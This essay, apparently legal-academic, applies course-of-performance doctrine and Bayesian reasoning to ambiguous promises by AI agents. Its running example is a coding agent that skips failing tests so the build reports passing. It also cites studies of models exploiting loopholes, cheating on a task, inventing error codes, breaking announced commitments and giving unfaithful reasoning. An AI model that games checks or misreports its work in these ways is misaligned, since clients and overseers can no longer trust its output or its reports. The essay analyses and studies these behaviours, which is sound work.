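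It would still be easier to accept the coding agent's departure as part of what its promise means than to accept Llama's, because skipping tests fits one reading of the coding agent's promise, while "expensive" contradicts "cheap". The researchers warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems, and none of their agents owed a client any work. But the games show how regular a departure can become without any sign that the other side accepts it.

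### Counting occasions

The official comment that excludes a single occasion of conduct, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, explains a section of the Code's article on sales. That section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance or Practical Construction*, sets much the same conditions as section 1-303. In the Wisconsin case *Novelly Oil Co. v. Mathy Construction Co*, the majority and dissent disagreed about the result but both accepted the single-occasion rule.

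One occasion can still have legal effects. According to the comment, a buyer who stays silent after accepting goods, or who fails to specify their defects, may lose rights on that occasion. By analogy, a client who accepts one repository with skipped tests might lose the right to complain about that repository, but that would not change what the next promise means.

One issue in the Ninth Circuit case was how many occasions are enough. Nanakuli's contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton and refused to hold the old price for 7,200 tons that Nanakuli had already committed to its customers. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court then reinstated it.

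Shell argued that its two earlier concessions were waivers and too few to show what the contract meant. The court replied that the comment requires more than one occasion but doesn't specify how many. Shell had raised its prices only twice between 1969 and 1974, so it had protected Nanakuli every time the situation arose. In an internal memo from 1970, one of the officials who had negotiated the contract also wrote of the need to "bargain" with Nanakuli over the increase, which suggested that Shell thought it owed Nanakuli something.

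Nanakuli didn't win on the two occasions alone. It also had what the court called overwhelming evidence that suppliers to the island's paving trade routinely protected their customers in this way. Even so, judges can learn from the reasoning to count the opportunities as well as the occasions. If an agent skipped failing tests shortly before the deadline on two nights, that is a consistent practice if those were the only nights when tests failed so late, but not if they failed that late on forty nights.

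### Why a thousand copies may amount to two occasions

A company raises its prices every year or so, while a deployer can start a thousand copies of an agent in an evening. If all the copies skip failing tests, the record will contain a thousand occasions, but these are hardly a thousand separate signs of what the promise meant, because the copies act alike for the same reason.

Statisticians have a standard way of adjusting for this. Let each episode count as 1 if the agent skipped tests and 0 if it didn't, let v be the variance of that result, and let r be the correlation between any two episodes. The average over n episodes then has a variance of (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average over m independent episodes would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of occasions:

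m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Every episode counts in full when r is 0, and any number of episodes counts as only one when r is 1. For values in between, m cannot exceed 1/r, however many copies the deployer runs.

| Correlation r | Effective number from 10 episodes | Effective number from 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, then, a thousand episodes are worth about two, and the last 990 add almost nothing to the first ten.

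The right value of r depends on what the judge wants to know. If the judge wants only to know how often this version skips tests, a thousand separate runs may well be close to a thousand independent observations. But the judge wants to know whether "passing" had come to allow skipping, and for that question all the runs share a single source, the training that produced this version. Here r measures how much of the variation in skipping is between versions rather than between runs of the same version. If the developer was equally likely to end up with a version that always skips tests or one that never does, r is 1, and the judge learns as much from the first night as from the next 999.

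*When Agents Lie* reports that Claude kept its announcement in all 1,000 of its turns in Weakest Link. In the same game, GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements and Llama broke 25%. Claude's turns were therefore strong evidence about Claude, but very weak evidence about whether any other model treats announcements in that game as binding.

Human conduct is correlated too. Shell's concessions in 1970 and 1971 came from the same company under the same contract, and the court did not discount them for that. But in 1970 Nanakuli protested and Shell agreed on a date with it, and Shell had to agree again the following year. A thousand copies of an agent can skip tests overnight without anyone on either side considering what the promise means. The legal rule could ignore correlation because merchants had no easy way to multiply occasions.

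A judge can't calculate r from the record of a single version that always skipped tests, because that record contains no variation. The deployer would have to supply results from other versions, or the judge would have to try several values of r and see whether the ruling changes.

Suppose the coding agent skipped failing tests on twenty nights before the disputed one. After the sixth night, the developer retrained it to handle failing tests differently and told the client, so only the fourteen later nights count. On five of those, the client wanted only a demonstration, which leaves nine. With r at 0.5, the nine nights amount to 1.8 occasions, fewer than the two in Nanakuli's case. With r at 0.2, they amount to about 3.5. Even at the higher figure, the nights don't establish a shared meaning unless the client knew the agent was skipping tests and didn't object.

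## Deciding whether the other side accepted the earlier conduct

The nine remaining nights of skipped tests count against the client as a course of performance only if the client knew about them, had an opportunity to object and did not object. If the nights are a course of dealing instead, checking the same three conditions is a good way to find out whether the two sides had a common understanding.

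### What the client knew

Unlike a merchant who can inspect a delivery of grain, a client sees only part of what an AI agent does and may receive just a short summary, a sample of the logs or a final score.

The statute requires the other side to have known about a course of performance. For a usage of trade, it is enough that the parties "are or should be aware" of it, in the version that the New York State Senate publishes. A client who could have opened the log but never did therefore hasn't accepted what was in it. The deployer controls the nightly report and can easily make sure that the client knows about skipped tests by putting them on its first line, which weakens any complaint that the rule favours clients who don't look.

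The client must also know the nature of the performance. If the summary reads "212 passed, 3 skipped", the client knows that three tests didn't run, but not that the agent switched them off because they were failing. Programmers also skip tests for innocent reasons, for example because a test applies only to another operating system. A summary that reads "all tests pass" is even less useful, because it repeats the ambiguous promise. Given that summary, or a bare score of 100, the client can take it in the broad sense each time while the deployer means it in the narrow one, and neither will notice the difference.

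Acceptance is harder to assess when the client reads only a sample of the logs. Suppose the client has a one in ten chance of opening any given night's log. If the agent skipped tests on nine nights, the chance that the client opened at least one of those logs is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. But a single occasion is not enough for a course of performance, and the chance that the client opened at least two is only about 23%. The judge should therefore find out which logs the client opened rather than assume that a client who reads samples has seen the pattern.

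### Whether the client could object, and did

An opportunity to object has to come early enough to affect the remaining work. If the agent made one promise for six nightly runs and the client got a single report at the end, the client had no chance to object before the work was over. With a report every morning, the client had five chances before the last run. The client also needs a way to object that lasts beyond the session. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions and the deployer offers no other channel, a complaint typed into the chat will be gone by the next night, and the deployer can hardly treat the client's later silence as acceptance.

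An agent may carry on as before even after someone objects. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on cancelled promises, the smaller models typically acknowledged the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday") and then booked the room a few turns later. So if the coding agent skipped tests again on the tenth night, that doesn't show that nobody complained on the ninth, and the judge has to look for a complaint directly.

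If a client reports that the checkout page crashes but doesn't know that the agent skipped the checkout tests, the client hasn't objected to the skipping, although the report suggests that they expected working code. An engineer who turns the skipped tests back on every morning has objected to the skipping, even without saying anything to the agent, and the deployer can see this in the repository's history.

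### Whether a high reward counts as acceptance

The coding agent may have received a high score after every night on which it skipped tests, and the developer may have used those scores in training. Merchants never faced the question of whether scoring and training an agent this way amounts to acceptance. There seems to be no case law on it, so the answer has to come from the wording of the statute.

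The argument that training an agent on its conduct counts as accepting that conduct is stronger than it first appears. A silent client only leaves the conduct alone, while training makes it more likely. If a firm paid a supplier a bonus after every late delivery, a court would struggle to believe that the firm objected to lateness. *The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (Benoliel, 2019) also includes reliance among the reasons for the doctrine. A party who repeatedly lets a practice go unchallenged leads the other side to expect that it may continue. Similarly, a deployer that sees high scores every night may reasonably conclude that nothing needs fixing.

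But the bonus shows acceptance only because the firm knew the deliveries were late. A scoring program that checks whether the test command returned 0 gives the same score to a repaired program and to a broken one whose failing tests were switched off, so its output can't show that anyone understood the difference. The score also covers the whole episode, so an agent that repaired forty faults and skipped three tests may have scored well because of the repairs. Some training methods compare attempts at the same task, and these can reinforce a shortcut merely because the other attempts scored lower.

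The statute also requires acceptance by "the other party", which here is the client, but the developer or the deployer usually runs the scoring. If their approval counted, the client could be treated as having accepted the conduct because the deployer chose a lenient scoring program.

The answer changes if the client does the scoring. A client who reads in the log that the agent skipped tests, and why, and then gives the night's work full marks has accepted the decision to skip them. If the client reads only the summary before giving full marks, the client has accepted only what it described.

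The question is harder when the client supplied the scoring program and never looked at the results. If the client knew that the program let skipped tests through, the choice of that program is good evidence for the narrow reading. The nine high scores add no further evidence, because the program would have produced them whatever anyone thought about skipping. If the client used the default command without considering skipped tests, even the choice of program is very weak evidence.

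A reward should therefore count as acceptance only if the client, or someone acting for the client, knew about the shortcut when giving it. Other rewards help explain why the agent kept skipping tests, but they are not evidence that the client agreed.

### Whose silence counts

A client is often a company, and several people there may see the agent's reports, such as the engineer who ordered the work, the engineer's manager and a colleague in sales. Wei and colleagues studied the closely related problem of who may release an agent from a promise. On their account, only the creditor, someone the creditor has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can do so. They call this power standing, and it doesn't depend on rank. If the agent made its promise to Alice, by default her manager can't cancel it, but a junior colleague whom Alice left in charge can.

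Standing is also a sensible test of whether silence counts as acceptance. Someone who couldn't release the agent by telling it to stop can hardly accept a shortcut on the client's behalf by not replying to an email. Likewise, approval from an AI reviewer on the client's side counts only if the client gave the reviewer authority to accept the work and the reviewer could see that the agent had skipped the tests.

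The experiments show that many current models keep track of standing poorly. The researchers put a workplace assistant in fifteen situations that differed in who spoke and how. Combining these with two policies, two delays, eight kinds of promise and three wordings gave 1,440 episodes. They ran six models and reported the 1,080 episodes they had not used for tuning. An unauthorised release meant the assistant dropped a promise on the word of someone without standing, without asking the creditor. An override meant it carried out a promise after someone with standing had cancelled it.

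Small and large models tended to make different errors. When the assistant had no policy about who could cancel, the small models Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B overrode a valid cancellation in 67% and 53% of runs. The larger Qwen3.8-27B did so in only 4%, and gpt-6.1-sol never did. But gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague directly cancelled it, and in every run when the manager did. Some of the dropped promises were just forgotten. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B failed to carry out 31% of the promises that nobody had tried to cancel.

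The researchers then added a one-paragraph policy stating who could cancel. Unauthorised releases fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol. The policy helped much less with overrides. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67% to 62%, and gpt-6-luna's rose from 21% to 49%.

Keeping a record of whether the promise still stood reduced overrides. The researchers gave five of the models a commitment ledger, in which the assistant wrote down each promise, the person it was owed to and any change in its status. The assistant saw the ledger again after every message.

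| Model | Overrides: no ledger, then ledger (no policy) | False releases in the ledger: no policy, then policy | Accuracy with policy: no ledger, then ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 6% | 67%, 46% | 44%, 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 0% | 77%, 1% | 63%, 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 4% | 84%, 14% | 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 24% | 85%, 68% | 35%, 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21%, 0% | 42%, 0% | 49%, 83% |

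A false release is a ledger entry that records a promise as cancelled when the speaker had no authority to cancel it. Without the policy, the ledgers contained many false releases, and the assistants acted on them. After adjusting for forgetting, Gemma's rate of unauthorised releases rose from 11% to 55% when it had a ledger. All five models were more accurate with both the ledger and the policy than with the policy alone, though only gpt-6-luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

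A judge in the coding case should therefore be wary of the agent's own notes. An entry such as "client is fine with skipped tests" may come from a remark by someone in sales, or from the deployer's account manager passing on what the client supposedly said. In runs without a policy, four of the six models checked with the creditor at most 10% of the time when somebody reported second-hand that the creditor had cancelled. The judge should ask for the original message and find out who wrote it. A ledger would be more useful in a later dispute if it also recorded who saw the skipped tests, when, and what they replied.

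The experiments used scripted chats with explicit cancellations, so they don't measure how models interpret silence. But a model that mistakes a colleague's remark for the creditor's decision is unlikely to interpret silence more accurately.

### Tolerance that has nothing to do with meaning

A client who knows about the earlier conduct and has the authority and opportunity to object may still keep quiet for reasons unrelated to what the promise meant. Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) bases its criticism of the Code on this point. It studies the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated its members' disputes since 1896. The association's arbitrators are experts in the trade, yet they don't allow a course of dealing or a course of performance to vary the written terms.

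Bernstein argues that traders follow one set of norms to preserve a relationship but want a neutral third party to apply another once the relationship has broken down. Benoliel retells one of Bernstein's examples. Small feed merchants often write contracts that require the seller to provide officially supervised weights, but they routinely accept each other's own weights because official weighing is expensive. In a dispute, they would still want the arbitrator to insist on official weights. Similarly, a client may overlook three skipped tests in a busy week and still expect a judge to hold the agent to the broad reading.

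This objection is strongest where there is a clear written term. The grain traders' arbitrators have four sets of detailed trade rules to apply, so they can disregard conduct. The coding agent's judge has one ambiguous phrase, and would use the client's tolerance to choose between its meanings, not to override a clear term. Benoliel reports that supporters of the doctrine also say conduct can fill gaps the parties left because they overlooked an unlikely event. Tests failing an hour before a deadline could be such an event.

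Still, Bernstein is right that silence may be a favour. The judge can allow for this by asking how much trouble an objection would have caused. A client who was two days from a launch and had no other agent to turn to had good reason to say nothing. If a one-line message would have stopped the skipping without causing anyone trouble, silence is better evidence that the client didn't mind.

Ben-Shahar objects in *The Tentative Case Against Flexibility in Commercial Law* (1999) that if a party can lose rights by tolerating a departure, parties who know this will stop tolerating departures. Scholars call this the rigidity effect, and Benoliel illustrates it with a gardener who has agreed to mow a lawn on Saturdays. An owner who allows a few Sundays may lose the right to insist on Saturdays, and so may refuse the first Sunday, even if the change would help the gardener and cause no inconvenience.

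Lawyers do give this kind of advice. Mayer Brown's *Understanding How ‘Course of Performance’ Principles Impact Financings* (2025) warns lenders that they may unintentionally change a loan agreement by routinely overlooking defaults. It recommends stating in writing that each concession is a one-time event and not a course of performance, so lenders can still make concessions. The coding agent's client could do the same by replying, "Fine for tonight, but skipped tests still don't count as passing." The rigidity effect is therefore real but fairly easy to avoid, at least for people who know about the rule.

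Many companies try to opt out of the doctrine in advance. Benoliel searched 1,550 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the American securities regulator between 2013 and 2018, and found that 80% required any modification to be in writing. Benoliel concludes that sophisticated companies resent the doctrine. The clause was more common in contracts that also required waivers to be in writing (98%, against 66% of the others), and Benoliel infers from this that the parties chose it deliberately. But lawyers who copied the same standard clauses into every contract would produce that pattern too. A ban on unwritten modifications also shows only that companies don't want conduct to change their terms. They may still accept it as evidence of what an ambiguous term means.

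With AI agents, the rigidity effect could take a more harmful form. A client can acquiesce in the shortcut only if it knows about it, so its safest course would be to stop reading the logs. A judge can remove that incentive by accepting a general reservation, made once at the start, that the client's silence about a night's work does not mean it agrees with how the agent did it. The deployer could then no longer rely on the client's silence, but it could still ask the client directly whether skipped tests are acceptable.

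### Three versions of the skipped tests

Suppose first that the client received "all tests pass" each morning, never opened a log, and so didn't know about the skipping. Then the client did not acquiesce to it, no matter how many nights went by or how high the agent scored. The judge can use the nine nights as evidence of the agent's habits, but not as evidence that both sides understood "passing" to include skipping.

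In the second version, the client's lead engineer saw the skipped tests and ignored them. The judge should start with what the engineer saw. A log entry reading "checkout test failing, marked to skip" is enough, unlike a line reading "3 skipped". If the engineer read several such entries, could have replied before the next run and had authority over the work, the statutory conditions are met. The silence then favours the narrow reading, and how strongly depends on why the engineer said nothing. An engineer who was on leave for most of the nine days didn't ignore the reports.

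Approval can be the best evidence of the three, but its value depends on what it covers. If the engineer wrote "skip those three and ship it", the approval covers three tests on one night, and perhaps only as a waiver. "Skips are fine as long as the build is green" is a general statement of what the client wants, and a judge could fairly read later promises in light of it. The judge should also check what the engineer knew at the time. If the engineer thought the agent was skipping tests for a feature the client had retired, the approval doesn't extend to tests the agent skipped because the checkout page was broken.

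## Working out how much the conduct proves

Once the judge has found that the client knew about the skipped tests and let them pass, the conduct counts as evidence, but it may be strong or weak. The judge can work this out by asking how likely the conduct would be if the promise had the broad meaning, and how likely it would be if the promise had the narrow one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

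new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means the conduct is equally likely on both readings, so it doesn't make either one more probable, however often the agent repeats it. Courts weigh conduct without putting numbers on it, but a judge who did use numbers would have to explain why a habit favours one meaning over the other.

### Two judges and the same three nights

This example uses invented figures and assumes that only the broad and narrow readings are left. Without looking at the history, the judge first gave the broad reading a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. On three earlier nights, tests failed and the agent skipped them. For now, the example treats the nights as independent and leaves aside what the client's silence proves.

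A trusting judge takes the agent's conduct as a sincere sign of what it understood. This judge thinks an agent that understood the promise narrowly would skip a failing test with probability 0.9, and one that understood it broadly would do so with probability 0.3. Each skip therefore multiplies the odds of the broad reading by 0.3/0.9, or one third. Three skips lower those odds from 4 to 1 to 4 to 27, a probability of about 13%.

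A wary judge notes that skipping saves work and scores well whatever the promise means, and so sets the chance of a skip at 0.70 if the broad reading is right and 0.95 if it isn't. Each skip then has a ratio of about 0.74, and three skips reduce the odds for the broad reading to 1.6, a probability of about 62%. The judges agree on every fact about the three nights but reach opposite rulings, mainly because they disagree about how often an agent would skip tests while understanding that it shouldn't.

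Now suppose that on one night the agent repaired the fault, although the repair took hours and skipping the test was as easy as ever. If the agent always either repairs the fault or skips the test, the wary judge puts the chance of a repair at 0.05 on the narrow reading and 0.30 on the broad one. The ratio is 6, so a single repair raises the probability of the broad reading from 80% to 96%.

| Conduct before the disputed night | Broad reading, trusting judge | Broad reading, wary judge |
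|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One skip | 57% | 75% |
| Three skips | 13% | 62% |
| One costly repair | 97% | 96% |
| Three skips and one costly repair | 51% | 91% |

The judges disagree widely about how much the skips prove but almost agree about the repair. By the wary judge's figures, about six skips cancel out one repair.

Nights that share a policy version are not independent, so a judge should use the effective number of occasions. As a rough adjustment, the nine nights left after the earlier steps count as 1.8 independent nights if the correlation between them is 0.5. The probability of the broad reading is then about 70% for the wary judge and 36% for the trusting one.

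The wary judge's figures follow from the trusting judge's if the agent acts on its understanding three nights in seven and skips regardless on the other four. The chance of a skip is then (3 × 0.3 + 4)/7 = 0.70 on the broad reading and (3 × 0.9 + 4)/7 = 0.96 on the narrow one.

The result changes if the agent is consistent, with a three in seven chance that it always acts on its understanding and a four in seven chance that it always skips. The chance of n skips in a row is then (3 × 0.3ⁿ + 4)/7 on the broad reading and (3 × 0.9ⁿ + 4)/7 on the narrow one. Three skips lower the probability of the broad reading from 80% to 73%, but after twenty it is back at 79%. An agent that acted on a narrow understanding would probably have repaired something in twenty nights, so the unbroken run suggests that the agent skips whatever it has promised, and further skips then give the judge almost no evidence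 about what the promise meant.

Models seem to differ in this way. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) scores models on a scale from 0 (maximises its payoff whatever the instructions) to 1 (follows instructions whatever the payoff). About 58% of the models tested were fully compliant and about 17% fully non-compliant, and models of similar size and capability fell into different groups. The benchmark tested instructions rather than ambiguous promises, and a model that obeys a clear order may still choose the easier meaning of a vague one. But the spread is wide enough that a judge shouldn't apply one model's figures to another.

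A deployer can estimate how often its own agent skips tests under each meaning of "passing". It can give the same policy version failing tests under two unambiguous promises, one that every test must run and pass and one that allows skipping, and count the skips under each. If the agent skips about as often under both, its past skipping is almost no evidence of what "passing" meant.

### Conduct that costs the party something

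The repair proves more than the skips because it went against the agent's interest. The best authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1877 decision in *Insurance Company v. Dutcher*. Annie Dutcher had insured her husband's life, paying 60% of each year's premium in money and giving the company a note for the rest. After four premiums she asked for a paid-up policy, which stays in force with no further payments. The contract based the size of that policy on premiums "paid in cash", and the company refused to issue it until she paid off $793.64 in debt. Until January 1871, however, the company had issued such policies without first requiring customers to pay their debt, and had treated their notes like money.

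The court gave this practice great weight, reasoning that parties "often claim more, but rarely less, than they are entitled to". A company that reads its contract generously at its own expense probably believes the contract requires that reading. But the court also said it would have ruled for Dutcher without the practice. The practice was also the company's treatment of policyholders in general, which would not be a course of dealing under section 1-303 unless Dutcher herself had been part of it. A deployer's costly repairs for other clients may likewise help show what it understood by "passing", but they can't establish that this client shared that understanding.

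Self-interest is also why courts want conduct from both sides. In *Chicago v. Sheldon* (U.S. Supreme Court, December Term 1869), a street railway had promised to keep a strip of road along its tracks "in good repair and condition". The court had to decide whether the railway also had to help pay for new paving. For years the city had charged other people for new paving but never the railway, until some property owners along the route complained. The court thought that each side usually favors the reading that suits its own interest, but saw little danger in adopting a reading that both had acted on.

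The railway's conduct proved little, because a company that pays nothing when nobody sends a bill might hold either view. The city's conduct was the useful evidence, since the city gave up money. In the coding case, the client is in the city's position. If the narrow reading is right, the best evidence for it will come from the client, who is harmed when the code breaks, and the agent's skips will add little.

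The client's silence therefore needs its own ratio. Suppose an engineer who expected working code, and could have stopped the skipping with a one-line message, would say nothing three times in ten, while one who didn't mind would say nothing nine times in ten. The ratio is then one third, and the wary judge's probability falls from 62% to 35%. If the engineer was two days from a launch and would have said nothing eight times in ten even when expecting working code, the ratio is close to 1, and the probability falls only to 59%.

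A repair is also weak evidence if the agent gave up little to make it. If the fault was a misspelt name that took a minute to fix, an agent that understood its promise narrowly might have fixed it too. If the chance of a repair is 0.25 on the narrow reading and 0.40 on the broad one, the repair raises the probability of the broad reading only from 80% to 86%. Some agents are also trained to be thorough and repair any fault they find. The judge should ask what the agent gave up, such as hours of computing or other tasks it left unfinished, and whether it repairs faults when it has promised nothing.

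The Canadian court that decided Shewchuk's pay dispute listed several signs that conduct is reliable evidence of what a contract means. In the summary by Blakes, the conduct should come from both parties, be intentional and consistent over time, occur soon after the contract and fit only one of the readings. That last requirement describes an extreme likelihood ratio, since the conduct would hardly ever happen under the other reading. Skipped tests don't come close to meeting it. Consistency suggests a settled view in a person, but it is a weaker sign in a trained agent, because an agent that skips tests regardless of the reading is the most consistent.

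### Conduct from before the dispute

Courts also prefer conduct from before the parties fell out. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Colony Trust Co. v. Omaha* (1913), the parties' practice over a considerable period before a controversy arises has "great, if not controlling, influence". An electricity company had permission to use the streets of Omaha for a "general electric light business", and the city later ordered it to stop supplying power and heat. But the city had taxed the receipts from that business and bought power from the company for its own use, and the company's lenders were entitled to rely on that conduct.

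Later courts have kept the preference. In a 1972 case about food service at the Kennedy Center, Judge Davis called it a truism that the parties' behaviour before a controversy often reveals more than the contract's text. Wilmer & Lee's *Playing Your Cards at Interpreting Federal Government Contracts* quotes a 1986 appeal decision that states the same rule for ambiguous contracts.

People who expect a lawsuit know which conduct will help them. After the client complains, the deployer may tell the agent to repair everything, and those repairs no longer go against anyone's interest, because they keep the client and improve the deployer's case. The judge should therefore determine when the client first complained and give little weight to skips or repairs after that date.

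This precaution is less useful for a learned agent than for a merchant, who usually has no special reason to build a record before a dispute. Training may have slanted the agent's record from the first night, so the judge still has to allow for the score's effect on that record.

### Exploiting a loophole on purpose

The wary judge's figure of 0.70 depends on an agent being able to understand what the client wants and skip the tests anyway. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models do this. They told each model to keep as many of its objects as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the objects, such as gold rings. Handing over one ring just about fits the words, but a person who asks for some rings nearly always wants more than one.

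When the researchers asked what the user wanted, all but three of the smaller models answered correctly every time. Llama-3.1-70B always answered correctly, yet it handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. It generally gave one regardless of how many it had or what they were worth. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while the Qwen models and the reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 tended to give more.

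Llama's rate is 66%, close to the wary judge's 0.70 for an agent that skips tests despite understanding the promise broadly. The task was very different, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that a figure that high is plausible. For a model that almost never exploits such gaps, the trusting judge's 0.3 could be too high.

A second experiment used rules such as "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", whose meaning depends on how the reader groups the words. The researchers ran each rule twice, swapping the payoffs. A model that always grouped the words the same way would win one round and lose the other, so an average above the midpoint in the card game meant the model had changed its reading to suit the payoff. Several of the stronger models scored above the midpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest among the proprietary models, though still far from the maximum.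 In one example, Claude worked out that its card earned 10 points, noticed the other grouping and claimed 90. When the rule allowed only one answer, the larger models nearly always accepted it.

A deployer can adapt the swap by asking the agent to act as a client who needs working code and decide whether another agent that skipped failing tests kept its promise. If the agent calls this a breach when it is the client but not when it made the promise, it is interpreting the promise to suit its own interest, and the judge should use figures like the wary judge's.

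The experiment is limited because the researchers gave the models the conflicting goal outright, each trial was a single exchange with no reaction from the user, and the models are now old. More recent work finds similar behaviour in agents doing technical tasks. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent trained to work from a computer's command line. In a code-breaking task, the agent copied the secret key out of the program instead of carrying out the attack. It called this "cheating", noted that the task didn't prohibit it and submitted the answer. A light check found only two clear cases, including this one, and both attempts scored zero.

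Larger measurements are becoming easier to make. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a shortcut in each of 89 coding tasks, so software can detect whether an agent used it. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut. A deployer could use the same method to measure how often its own agent takes a shortcut it knows the client wouldn't want.

### Breaking a promise, or being unable to keep it

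An agent may also break an unambiguous promise. In the games run by Shi and colleagues, each announcement named a single action, so a difference over meaning can't explain the 56.6% rate of broken announcements. Every model was prompted to maximise its payout, and the rate ranged from about 29% for one small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers sorted the departures by who gained. On average, models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it. The games differ in other ways too, so harm may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that a judge should ask how the skip would have looked to the agent. Skipping a test for a feature that nobody uses is more consistent with a broad promise than skipping the checkout test, so the judge should give it a higher probability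 under the broad reading. Broken promises are not always selfish, since models also departed from their announcements to their own disadvantage in 27.7% of the cases where that could help the group.

Inability is a more innocent explanation. If the test needed a network connection that the agent didn't have, the agent would have skipped it whatever it had promised, so the ratio is 1. Tang and colleagues found failures in 45.9% of responses from small models that had no tool for acting later. Inability accounts for most of these failures. In the rest, the models claimed to have done something they hadn't.

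Adding a few sentences that told the small models what their system could do cut their failure rate to 25.0%. In a separate set-up with a scheduling tool, the rate was 14.8%. Neither change altered the users' requests, so the original failures are weak evidence of how the models understood those requests.

Tang and colleagues can identify an impossible promise from the agent's configuration, without asking the agent. A promise is impossible if the agent has no tool that can do the job, if it won't be running at the right time, or if the work depends on somebody it can't instruct. The judge in the coding case can likewise check whether the agent had the network access, permissions and time to repair the fault. If it didn't, the judge leaves that night out of the calculation.

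An agent's own account of its limits is weak evidence. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, found that agents that couldn't follow all their rules invented error codes. A note such as "test skipped, server unreachable" therefore needs a connection log to support it.

### Whether reasoning records can separate the explanations

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but Hoffman doubts that a trustworthy account of why the agent acted exists for most current models. Hoffman calls such an account a fidelity record and distinguishes it from a provenance record, which contains what the agent was told, what it had authority to do, which tools it used and what it committed to, with times and signatures. Companies are well on the way to providing provenance records.

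The provenance record is enough to check whether the agent was unable to act differently, and it can show whether the agent opened the failing test's output before skipping the test. But it can't show whether the agent believed "passing" included skipped tests or merely found the wording convenient, because it would run the same commands either way.

An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it understood the client's wishes. Hoffman cites 2025 work by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints only about a quarter of the time when they had changed its answers. Shi and colleagues had another model grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models, the majority showed little or no recognition that the agent was breaking its word. The prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, which may explain some of the omissions. Either way, a judge can't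 treat reasoning that never mentions the client's wishes as proof that the agent misunderstood them.

Agents sometimes explain their conduct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studies purchasing assistants under pressure to ignore company rules, for example by choosing an uncertified supplier to save money, and reports that they justified their violations openly. But an agent's justification isn't necessarily what caused the violation, since an agent that needs an excuse has a reason to write one.

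The rule about conduct against interest applies to these records too. If the coding agent wrote that skipping the checkout test was cheating, that is strong evidence against the narrow reading, because an agent that thought skipping was allowed would rarely call it cheating. If it wrote that skipped tests count as passing, the judge should give the remark little weight, because it supports the reading that saves the agent work. But Hoffman warns that incentives can lead agents to leave reasoning out of the visible record, and a developer that penalises agents for admitting to shortcuts may train them to stop making such admissions.

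Questioning the agent afterwards is a worse guide to what it promised than examining its past conduct. The agent would produce a new explanation, perhaps a different one each day, because as a witness it has, in Hoffman's words, "no past self to be faithful to". Its answer would also come after the dispute began.

Hoffman reports an argument by Gervais and Nay that none of this matters, because contract law looks at what words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person and has never needed to know what anyone was actually thinking. Hoffman accepts this only in part, because courts sometimes look for what the parties understood when the words are ambiguous. Hoffman also drafts a clause in which the parties agree not to use agents' prompts, configurations, logs and reasoning to interpret their contract, with exceptions for matters such as fraud and disputed authority.

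Such a clause would hurt the coding agent's client more than it helped. It would exclude the self-serving remarks, which prove little anyway, but also the admission of cheating and the configuration that shows whether the agent could have made the repair. A narrower clause could exclude only the explanations an agent gives after the event.

All these methods need a history, and Hoffman points out that many deals between agents won't have one. Two programs that close a single deal overnight have no earlier transactions and no shared habits. Hoffman compares this to *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case about a cargo on a ship called *Peerless*, in which two ships of that name made the same voyage and nothing showed which one the contract meant. Without a history, the judge has nothing to multiply the odds by, so the odds on the first reading stay as they were.

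The calculation assumes that the parties shared one of the two meanings. If they didn't, a court can use a tie-breaker such as *contra proferentem*, under which it reads an ambiguous phrase against the side that wrote it, in this case the agent.

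## Whether past conduct makes rulings more consistent

The trusting judge and the wary judge agreed until they saw the agent's record, and then they ruled in opposite ways. Seeing the record can therefore make rulings less consistent as well as more consistent, and only experiments can show which happens more often.

### What would have to be consistent

Rulings can be consistent in three senses. Repeatability means that a judge gives the same ruling each time it sees the same promise. Agreement means that different judges give the same ruling on the same promise. Constancy means that a promise keeps its meaning over time, as the record grows and a newer model replaces the judge.

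A judge can rule consistently and still disagree with other judges. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised people on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and they could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each model was highly repeatable, but a firm that replaced one with the other would have received the opposite advice almost every time. The models were giving advice, not interpreting a promise, but a change of judge could affect interpretation in the same way.

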